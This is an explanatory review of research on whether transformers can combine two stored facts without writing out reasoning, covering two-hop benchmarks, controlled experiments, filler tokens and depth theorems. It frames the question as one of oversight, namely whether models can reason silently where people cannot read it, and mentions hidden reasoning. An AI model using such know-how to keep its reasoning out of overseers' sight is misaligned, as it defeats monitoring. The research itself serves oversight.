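# Is the transformer's failure to combine stored facts silently a fundamental limit of its architecture?

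## What is latent fact composition, and what would make its failure a fundamental limit?

Latent fact composition is when a language model combines two or more facts stored in its weights to answer a question without writing out the intermediate steps. Researchers study it mainly with two-hop questions, which require one fact to identify an unnamed entity and a second fact about that entity. Language models often get these questions wrong even when they correctly answer a separate question about each fact. Some researchers attribute this failure to the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models, and others to the way developers train it.

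The answer matters for overseeing AI systems, which is why Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied the question in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. If a model cannot combine even two facts silently, it would presumably have to write out more complicated reasoning, where people could read it.

### One question, two facts

Take the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which a model has to complete with a name. Two facts settle it: the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, and the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono. John Lennon links the two facts but appears nowhere in the sentence, and researchers call such a link the bridge entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, and treat the relation as a function from subject to object.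 In that notation the example reads

spouse(performer(Imagine)) = Yoko Ono

with the inner function as the first hop and the outer one as the second. Longer chains work the same way. Asking for the birthplace of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" would make three hops.

Both facts must be stored, meaning that the model learned them in training and keeps them in its weights. The task is easier when the prompt contains both facts. Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts in separate documents and found that the models could not compose them silently at all, but a model did answer some two-hop questions when the prompt contained facts of the same kind.

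Having the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought, helps even more. Here the chain would be "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono". Once the model has written "John Lennon", it only has to retrieve the name of his spouse, which it could already do.

### Why written words help

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and some of the largest models have more than a hundred. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms the state at each position separately. The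 feed-forward networks hold most of the model's facts, and earlier research suggests that a given fact is stored mostly in the networks of a few neighbouring layers. After the final layer, the model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

A single formula contains everything that matters for the "Imagine" question. With i for the position and ℓ for the layer,

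state(i, ℓ) = F_ℓ( state(1, ℓ−1), …, state(i, ℓ−1) )

The function F has the subscript ℓ because every layer has its own weights. Everything on the right-hand side comes from layer ℓ−1, so information can move up the stack, or across to a later position, but never down. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) objected early on, in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, that a layer cannot use the higher-level results the network has already computed for earlier words.

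*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages by which a transformer completes the "Imagine" sentence correctly. Shallow layers retrieve John Lennon, and deeper layers then retrieve his spouse. The stages must happen in this order. Balesni and colleagues consider a model that stores the fact about the performer in its twentieth layer and the fact about the spouse in its tenth. The model would retrieve John Lennon ten layers too late to use the fact about his spouse. It could still answer "Who is the spouse of John Lennon?" because the name is in the input, where every layer can use it. So a model can answer both simple questions correctly and still fail the combined one.

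The order in which facts are stored across the layers probably doesn't fully explain the failure. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would happen to be in the right order, and more than half if the model stored some facts in several places. Balesni and colleagues make this calculation, but they measured accuracy no better than chance on invented facts learned separately.

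A written token gets around the restriction because it carries information from the top of the stack back to the bottom. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes how the top hidden state gives a probability distribution, the distribution gives a token, and the token enters below the first layer at the next position. Once the model has written "John Lennon", it no longer matters which layer holds the fact about his spouse. The name also returns in the form it had in the training data. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this helps too, since a hidden state that is good for producing the words "John Lennon" may be a poor starting point for looking up facts about him.

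*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues more generally that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through written text, which then acts as the model's working memory. But two lookups are not long for a network with dozens of layers. A shortage of layers may well explain failures on long chains, but it is a much less obvious explanation for the failure on the "Imagine" example.

### What the controlled tests hold out

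A correct answer to a real-world question is weak evidence that a model combined two stored facts, because its training text may have contained the answer to "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" directly. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. Later studies followed the design of *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). In one setting, the researchers generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and randomly divided the 40,000 facts into a group of 95% and a group of 5%. The training set included every individual fact from both groups, but two-hop examples from only the larger group.

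This gives two tests. The easier one, called in-distribution, uses new combinations of facts that have each appeared in some other composition. In the running example, the model has trained on "The birthplace of the performer of Imagine is Liverpool" and "The spouse of the performer of Jealous Guy is Yoko Ono", and now has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model that passes has at least not memorised the answer whole. The harder test, for systematic generalisation, uses facts from the smaller group, so the model has seen the performer and spouse facts only as separate statements. Kohli and colleagues compare this to rare knowledge that appears in plain text somewhere in the training data but never in the answer to a reasoning question. Wang and colleagues' transformer eventually passed the easier test, long after it had fitted its training data, but it never passed the harder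 one, even after 2 million training steps.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, then separated the two hops, since either fact or both may be new to composition. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used the same four-way division and found the same pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on unseen questions |
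|---|---|---|
| composed in training | composed in training | succeeds after long training |
| never composed | composed in training | improves, but later |
| composed in training | never composed | fails |
| never composed | never composed | fails |

The failure clearly occurs at the second hop. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by letting certain facts appear in the training questions only as the first hop. The model then failed whenever a test question needed one of those facts as its second hop.

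Studies also differ in how much they hold out, so their results are harder to compare than their shared terms suggest. Wang and colleagues withhold facts, so a test question may still run through an entity that served as a bridge in training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, withhold whole entities. They build two separate worlds of 500 entities each and take all their two-hop training examples from one of them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, do the same with invented people. These tests are stricter because the bridge entity has never appeared in a two-hop training example.

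### Four things "fundamental" can mean

Kohli and colleagues call the failure a "fundamental limitation of transformers". Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, conclude that it is "not a fundamental architecture limitation". Karmim and colleagues also write of a fundamental limit, but they mean a limit on what the kinds of extra training data they tried can achieve. The debate involves at least four different claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

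The strongest claim is that no setting of the weights would let a given transformer do the task. Only a proof can establish such an expressive limit, because a failed training run doesn't rule out weights it never reached. One working set of weights refutes it. For two hops, such weights could store one copy of each fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers, so that either hop can use it. Wang and colleagues found this arrangement inside their trained model, though only for facts that had served as second hops in training. As further evidence against a two-hop limit, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a large commercial model from Google, answers 60% of one set of two-hop questions without writing out any reasoning. An expressive limit is more plausible for long chains, and theorems about depth are mostly about computations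 whose number of steps keeps growing.

If suitable weights exist but ordinary training fails to find them, the transformer has a learnability limit. Establishing such a limit would require showing that working weights exist and that training misses them across random starting points, model sizes and very long runs. A single ordinary training method that reliably succeeds would refute it. Zhang and colleagues took a transformer that had failed on second hops it had never composed, and trained only its layers from the fifth upward on the missing single facts, which they supplied as hidden states in place of tokens. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially. Since the architecture had not changed, the result is evidence against an expressive limit. It is much weaker evidence against a learnability limit, because developers do not normally train language models by inserting hidden states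 into the middle layers.

Whether a model learns to compose facts can also depend on which tokens it is trained to predict. Most controlled studies train a model to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen built a modified network that composed unfamiliar facts almost perfectly when they trained it to predict only the answer. When they trained it to predict every token, its accuracy rose and then fell.

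Another possible cause is training data that don't reward the model for learning to combine facts. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't reward a transformer for keeping a copy of a fact in its upper layers if the fact never occurs as a second hop. Karmim and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from 100,000 invented biographies. Their models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy, but answered only 1 to 2% of two-hop questions correctly for people who had never appeared in a composed sentence, whichever of nine kinds of extra training text the researchers added. Researchers can test this explanation by changing only the data. If composition then appears, the old data were at least part of the obstacle. If it doesn't appear under any data that researchers can devise, the network or the training method becomes a more likely cause.

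Venuto and Venuto ran a test of this kind. They added copies of all the single facts, with the relation placed where the second relation of a two-hop question would be. Their unchanged eight-layer transformer learned to compose the held-out facts without being given any composed examples of them. This result casts doubt on Karmim and colleagues' suggestion that exposure to composition is necessary, at least as a general rule. However, it comes from an artificial world of 200 entities that lacks the messiness of natural language.

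Even when the training data helps explain the failure, the architecture can still affect whether a network learns composition from that data. Looped transformers trained by Kohli and colleagues generalised systematically from data on which a standard transformer failed. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so it can use one copy of a fact at either hop.

The mildest claim is that a transformer can learn latent composition but needs extra parameters or data to do it. The double storage that Wang and colleagues describe takes extra parameters, but for two hops the network never needs to hold more than twice the number of single facts. The extra data may be the bigger problem. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on chains of two, three and four facts. In their larger world, three-hop questions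 took ten times as many training questions as two-hop ones, and four-hop questions took a hundred times as many. They attribute the growth mainly to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original amount of data.

Curves like these, which show how the training requirement grows with the number of hops, are the right evidence for the claim, and a method that stopped that growth would count against it. Teaching the short chains first lowered the requirement but didn't remove it. These results concern new combinations of familiar material, so the requirement for systematic generalisation could be quite different. A requirement that multiplies with every hop may also be as hard to overcome in practice as an impossibility.

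Wang and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues make the best case for blaming the architecture. They argue that because a transformer's layers are separate, it must learn the same fact again at another depth before it can use that fact as a second hop, while a network that reuses its layers can learn it once. The best case for blaming training, made by Venuto and Venuto, is that an unchanged transformer composed facts it had never composed before as soon as its training data presented them in a suitable form.

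## How often do current language models fail at it?

Language models almost always fail at some kinds of two-hop question and only occasionally at others. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on questions for which it knew both single facts. It answered 84.5% of them correctly when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5.7% when it was a year. Earlier measurements are harder to interpret because a model could answer many of their questions without combining facts.

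### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues made one of the early measurements, published in 2023. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts, and found that the models often failed a question even when they could answer each of its two parts. They called this shortfall the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, use the same measure, which is a simple fraction:

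gap = (questions with both hops right but the combined answer wrong) / (questions with both hops right)

If a model knows both facts behind 200 questions and answers 120 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 40%. This percentage leaves out questions where the model lacks one of the facts, because failing those isn't evidence about composition. For example, a model that doesn't know who performed "Imagine" can't name the performer's spouse.

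Karmim and colleagues cite Press's study as evidence that the gap persists as models grow, and they found the same with their invented biographies. They conclude that the gap is "a pretraining failure, not a capacity limit". Their result suggests that the models weren't simply too small, but it is weaker evidence about the architecture, since larger models of the same design would share any flaw in it.

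Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap shrinks as models get larger, but more and more slowly. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and then a new input, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. Their widest comparison used four tasks with 100 questions each. Two tasks rely on encyclopedic facts and ask for the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country where a park is located. The other two ask for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym and for twice the sum of a number and 100.

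| Model | Reasons in writing first | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | no | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | no | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | no | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | no | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 31% |
| GPT-4o | no | 49% |
| o4-mini | yes | 18% |

The gap was no smaller in the instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama 3 model than in the 70-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model has more layers. If having too few layers were the main obstacle on these tasks, the extra layers should have narrowed the gap.

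The two reasoning models could write out intermediate steps but still failed on 18% and 31% of the questions, so some of their errors must have causes other than a failure to combine facts silently. For instance, a model may misread what the ten examples have in common or give a correct answer in the wrong form. The other models presumably make some of these errors too, so the figures in the table probably overstate how often silent composition fails.

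The gap also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on all 18 of their tasks, and its gap ranged from 20% to 100%. Across tasks, the share of questions for which the model knew both hops did not predict at all how often it got the combination right. One task, similar to the "Imagine" example, asked for the birth year of a song's performer. The model got both single hops and the combined answer right on fewer than ten of that task's 958 questions.

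### Each hop on its own

In their earlier study, Yang and colleagues measured what happens inside the network to try to find out which hop went wrong, since a failure rate doesn't show this. They built a dataset of 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them through three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

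For the first hop, they took the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read it as if it came from the final layer. This method, called the logit lens, gives a probability for every token. Their score for how strongly the model recalls the bridge entity at layer ℓ is

recall(ℓ) = log P_ℓ(first token of "Stevie Wonder")

where P_ℓ is the probability read from that layer. They then compared the score with the one for a prompt that mentions a different song, such as "Thriller". If the model identifies the singer, the score should be higher for "Superstition". It was higher in about 70% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

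For the second hop, they intervened in the network to raise the recall score, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for the simple prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions should move closer if the model uses the bridge entity to look up the mother, and they did in about 60% of cases. The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

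As in the later tests, the results varied greatly by question type. For up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop, but performance on the second hop stayed about the same from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues thought this might indicate a fundamental limitation in "today's architecture or pretraining", so the cause could be either one.

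These percentages count any shift in the right direction, however slight, even if the model still gives the wrong answer, so they are not success rates. The method may also miss composition spread over several positions or layers, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the models' true ability could be higher than they measured.

### Right answers without composition

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge entity, for instance if it saw the first entity and the answer together in training. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The two facts are that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Olympics that year. But many documents mention both Johansson and the United States, so the model could learn to associate them without retrieving the year.

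The other way is to guess from the wording. "The United States" often follows "the country of", and a model that always gave this answer would sometimes be right.

Press and colleagues had tried to write questions whose answers were unlikely to appear in training data, but didn't check this against a collection of text. Yang and colleagues searched one large public collection and found that the celebrity and the answer appeared together for 85% of the 8,693 questions, and for all 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country. A correct answer to most of these questions is therefore poor evidence of composition, although this doesn't prove that the models had memorised the answers, since a document can mention two names without connecting them.

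Yang and colleagues built a stricter dataset, SOCRATES, in three steps:

- They chose pairs of facts that are well known separately but seldom mentioned together. They left out questions with a more direct route to the same answer, including the one about Johansson, who was also born in the United States. They also left out questions where a name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does.
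- They searched about 4.8 billion public documents and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names. Developers rarely publish their training data, so this collection served as a substitute. High scores on certain kinds of question persisted when they extended the check to the whole web with Google Search.
- During testing, they also gave each model versions of the question with the crucial information removed. The Olympics question, for instance, would mention "the person" instead of Scarlett Johansson. If the model still produced the right answer, they discarded the question for that model as one it could have guessed. They also discarded responses that named the bridge entity or listed several possible answers.

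SOCRATES contains 7,232 test cases. Its score, called latent composability, uses only questions without obvious shortcuts. It is the share of these that a model answers correctly when it also answers both single-fact questions correctly, which equals 100% minus the compositionality gap on the same questions.

Yang and colleagues also built a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but none of these precautions. Models scored about three times as high on it, on average. Shortcuts probably account for much of this difference. But the document search may also have selected for harder questions, because two entities that never share a document are likely to be less prominent.

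Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the best of the 41 models tested on SOCRATES, scored only 8.4% and 7.6% overall. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its score rose to 92.8%. Models almost never got a question right silently but wrong with written reasoning. GPT-4o could therefore recall the facts and interpret the questions, and nearly all of its failures came from having to answer silently.

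Larger models did only slightly better. On questions where all the compared models knew both facts, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Size made a much bigger difference when the models could reason in writing.

The strongest evidence that some silent composition is genuine comes from OLMo 7B, a small model. Its training data are public, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the first entity and the answer never appeared together in them. They found 110 cases in which the model could recall both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered the combined question correctly at some point in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of those 13 it had learned the single facts first. So even a small transformer trained on ordinary text can combine a few facts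 that no training document had connected.

### Countries and years

The low overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. Of the 7,232 cases in SOCRATES, 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. The largest group consists of 4,484 questions about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. If there had been equal numbers of country and year cases, GPT-4o would have averaged about 45% on them.

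Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed nearly the same contrast as GPT-4o, with 82.6% for countries and 6.7% for years. The difference was far smaller with written reasoning, so it isn't simply due to confusing year questions.

A shortage of layers doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a model with too few layers for two lookups should fail at every question that needs two. Finding the anthem of the country where a university is located takes two lookups, and so does finding the Nobel laureate for the year someone was born. The same model usually gets the first right and almost always gets the second wrong.

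The architecture could still contribute through the double storage that Wang and colleagues described, since a model may have learned second copies of its facts about countries but not of its facts about years. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined, in which case the data would determine which facts get a second copy. The model probably has room for second copies of the facts about years, since a list of Nobel laureates in literature has only about one name per year.

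The second copy may not fully explain the failures in real models either. Yang and colleagues inserted hidden states from Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, into other prompts to see which entity it would then name. The model named the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year, so in the year questions the first hop may often fail before a second lookup can begin. The controlled experiments with invented facts, by contrast, located the failure at the second hop.

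The high score for countries shows that silent composition can work well for certain facts, but it doesn't show that it works for countries in general. Of the 166 country cases, 101 ask for the national anthem of a university's country, and filtering during the tests left fewer cases for each model. A university's name may also hint at its country, even after the most obvious cases were removed.

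A correct answer also doesn't always mean that the model went through the bridge entity, even when it knows both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to examine the small Llama 3 model's hidden states when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. They usually found no sign of the director. When the task was to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, however, the English antonym clearly appeared before the Spanish one. The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form, but the model may sometimes get from the film to the year directly. Failure rates based only on wrong answers could therefore understate how often composition fails.

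### Newer models and filler tokens

Some of the newer models that have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do considerably better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions in tests by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that it scored 18% on Greenblatt's three-hop questions when it answered directly, and 34% when it first received 300 filler tokens.

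Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, give the model more positions to compute on before it answers, without adding information about the question. These scores can't be compared directly with those on SOCRATES, because the questions are different. Outsiders also can't inspect Gemini's computation, so they can't easily rule out hidden reasoning.

Brauer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of task and placed filler tokens between the question and the answer:

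| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one stored fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two stored facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Give the last letter of a name that the model must first find | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The third task is the closest to the "Imagine" example. One question asks for the last letter in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, so the model has to find the capital before it can find the letter. Without filler, the two models failed on 39% and 31% of such questions. These rates count all wrong answers, so they may include questions where a model had not learned the capital.

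Adding a row of filler dots improves results even though the dots contain no facts and the model's weights stay the same. Some failures must therefore come from how the model uses what it already knows, rather than from missing knowledge. This doesn't explain why the additional positions help, since they don't add layers.

Filler doesn't help every model on every task, though. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task with filler but didn't improve on addition. Filler changed about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers on two-fact addition from wrong to right, but overall accuracy rose by only three points, so it must also have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

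Redwood Research found a similar effect in mathematics. Filler text raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer immediately. Repeating the problem statement several times helped about as much.

Redwood Research's later paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures a question's difficulty by how long a person needs to solve it, or by the fewest reasoning tokens another model, o3-mini, needs to solve it. Unlike a count of hops, these measures can be used to compare very different problems. But the tests cover silent reasoning in general and don't isolate the retrieval of stored facts.

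Silent composition can be difficult even when the model has nothing to retrieve. In one task used by Brauer and colleagues, the model solves a chain of equations, and the prompt contains everything it needs. A shortened example is "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?", which takes four arithmetic steps. DeepSeek V3 failed on 69% of these problems without filler.

In many of its wrong answers on two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 also retrieved both facts but failed to add them. One question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). When the model answered such questions incorrectly after filler, its hidden states still tended to contain the two numbers but not their sum.

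The names of both elements are in the prompt, so the model can retrieve the two atomic numbers at the same time. In the "Imagine" question, the model needs the result of the first lookup before it can do the second. Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that this dependence is harder to handle when the facts are stored in the weights than when they are in the prompt. The equations suggest a second difficulty, which grows with the number of steps and could remain even if a model had every fact stored where it needed it.

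## Do theorems about transformer depth rule out two-hop lookup?

Theorems about transformer depth don't rule out two-hop lookup. The main ones apply to problems that grow with the length of the prompt, or to facts that the prompt lists. The "Imagine" question has an eight-word prompt, needs two lookups however much the model knows, and relies on facts stored in the weights. A transformer with the right weights can answer it using two layers. The theorems are more relevant to long chains of lookups, where depth does set a limit.

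### Problems that a fixed number of layers can't solve

Complexity theorists often study parallel computation using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

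A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length. Solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve under three conditions:

- The depth stays below some constant, however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n³.
- Every gate is a threshold gate, which counts the ones among its inputs and checks whether there are at least k of them, or at most k, for some fixed k.

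For example, a gate that checks for at most three ones outputs 0 when its inputs are 110011. Threshold gates can also act as the usual logic gates: AND checks that all the inputs are ones, OR checks for at least one, and NOT checks that its only input is a zero.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. For a prompt of n tokens, each number can have on the order of log n bits, which is enough to point to any position in the prompt but not to pack a long prompt into a single state. They proved this for uniform TC0, a strict version in which one program with very little memory can generate every circuit in the family. Without this condition, TC0 contains some problems that no algorithm can solve.

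The limit comes from transformers computing in parallel. Within a layer, all positions are computed at the same time, so a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. Each layer translates into a circuit of constant depth, and a fixed number of layers still gives constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal call this a tradeoff because the same parallelism makes it practical to train transformers at huge scale. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to numerical precision far beyond what is practical, so more exact arithmetic wouldn't remove it.

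Showing that a problem lies outside TC0 usually takes an unproved assumption. Researchers start with a problem that is among the hardest in some larger class, then assume that TC0 really is smaller than that class. Complexity theorists widely accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved the ones in this table:

| Problem | What it takes to exclude it |
|---|---|
| Decide whether two points in a network are connected | TC0 is smaller than L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
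| Solve a system of linear equations when no unknown may be negative | TC0 is smaller than P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Decide whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence | TC0 is smaller than P |
| Decide whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent | TC0 is smaller than P |
| Decide whether any logical formula can be true | TC0 is smaller than NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check |

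Of these, connectivity is the most like combining facts. If the points are entities and the links are facts, solving it means determining whether a chain of facts of any length leads from one entity to another.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result applies only to large enough inputs, so a transformer may still solve small cases of all these problems. The result also covers only a single forward pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output.

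A two-hop question over a fixed set of facts is well inside TC0. Wang and colleagues' invented world has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, which gives 2,000 × 20 × 20 = 800,000 two-hop questions. A circuit can use one gate to detect each question and a second level of gates to produce the answer. Each second-level gate outputs one bit by checking whether the first level has detected any question whose answer has that bit set to 1. This circuit is large, but it has only two main levels, and its depth and size stay fixed because the questions never get longer. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a transformer can answer them.

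### How many layers a longer chain needs

If a fixed number of layers is too few for arbitrarily long chains, it matters how quickly the number has to grow. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that it can grow very slowly. Their construction for connectivity doubles the length of the paths it covers at each stage. Write B(ℓ, i, j) for the statement that a path of at most 2^ℓ steps leads from point i to point j. Then

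B(ℓ+1, i, j) is true if, for some point k, B(ℓ, i, k) and B(ℓ, k, j) are both true

One layer checks every possible midpoint k, and the next layer checks whether any of them worked. Setting up the problem and reading off the answer takes another 18 layers, so a network of n points needs

layers = 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, this covers networks of up to 128 points, and with 80 layers it covers about 2.1 billion.

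These figures far exceed what a real model could achieve. The construction needs n³ extra tokens to hold the midpoints, which is about 2.1 million for 128 points and around 10²⁸ for the largest network that 80 layers could cover. Some of the attention heads also have to look at later positions, which the attention in ordinary language models can't do.

Merrill and Sabharwal give a similar result for tracking a changing state, such as the order of some objects after a series of swaps. For a sequence of length n, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, so 32 layers are enough for 64 steps and 80 layers for about 262,000. This result doesn't require the extra tokens.

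They also checked whether training produces solutions like these. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track permutations of five objects, and measured the longest sequence on which the best training run for each size reached 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their theoretical construction. Extra width helped far less, since doubling it in six-layer models extended the sequence by only about seven steps.

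Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that is closer to multi-hop questions. The prompt is a sequence of letters, and each hop goes back to the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. Take the sequence

b a e b c a b e b d e a

The final letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

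The obvious method takes one layer per hop, but doubling works here too. Every position first finds where its own hop leads. Each position can then copy the result from the position it points to, which takes it two hops ahead, then four, then eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that the number of layers needed for k hops is at most

layers = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where these brackets mean rounding down. Two hops take three layers and sixteen hops take six. When they trained small transformers on sequences of 100 letters, each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops that a model could learn. A four-layer model did well up to four hops, a five-layer model up to eight, and a six-layer model up to sixteen. The attention patterns in the trained models also resembled the construction in the proof.

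Sanford and colleagues also argue that a much shallower transformer of limited width cannot do the task. This lower bound depends on the conjecture that, in parallel computing, the number of communication rounds needed to tell one large ring of points from two rings half its size grows with the logarithm of the large ring's size. The bound also assumes that the number of hops grows as a power of the prompt length, so it does not apply to a question with exactly two hops.

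On these tasks, trained models used their layers almost as well as the theory allows. By Sanford and colleagues' formula, eight layers are enough for over a hundred hops when everything is in the prompt. Yet a standard eight-layer transformer failed on two hops over stored facts when no training example had combined the second fact with another.

### Why one layer can't combine two listed facts

One theorem does concern combining just two facts. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single-layer transformer can't reliably do this if the prompt lists too many facts.

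In their setting, the prompt first lists the mother of each of n people and then the profession of each of n people. It ends with a request for the profession of John's mother. If g maps a person to their mother and f maps a person to their profession, the answer is f(g(John)), which the layer has to produce at the position of the word "John".

A layer's attention at "John" can easily find the entry for John's mother, Helen. But the same attention step also has to search the list of professions, before the first lookup has returned Helen as the name to search for. The layer could succeed only by carrying the whole list of professions forward at once, and attention can carry only a limited amount of information.

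Peng and colleagues measure that limit with an argument about three people who send each other messages:

1. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and has to work out f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other.
2. Grace can simply send g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to let Xavier find the value of f for any of the n possible inputs. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so she needs n log₂ n bits to identify hers. If she sends fewer, two different functions must share the same message. They differ for at least one input, and if that input turns out to be g(x), Xavier can't tell which answer is right.
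3. A transformer layer that solved the problem would give Faye a short message to send. The output of an attention head is a weighted average over all the tokens, so it splits into separate contributions from Faye's tokens, Grace's tokens and Xavier's:

output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

4. For each head, Faye only has to send F, which consists of d numbers, and F′, which is a single number. If each number has p bits and there are H heads, her whole message has H(d+1)p bits. Xavier can do the remaining calculation himself.

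So if the layer always gave the right answer, Faye would have described f in H(d+1)p bits. This is impossible whenever

H(d+1)p < n log₂ n

Suppose a layer has 32 heads, d is 4,096 and each number has 16 bits. The left-hand side is then 32 × 4,097 × 16 = 2,097,664 bits, and the right-hand side exceeds it once n is above about 124,000. However, d is the size of one head's output, and transformers usually divide their width among the heads, so a model with a width of 4,096 and 32 heads has only 128 numbers per head. That lowers the left-hand side to 66,048 bits and the threshold to about 5,300 people.

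Above the threshold, the theorem implies only that the layer gets some questions wrong. If Faye's message is R bits too short, the layer's error rate on random questions is at least R / (3n log₂ n). This lower bound never exceeds one third, however long the lists become, but the true error rate could be much higher.

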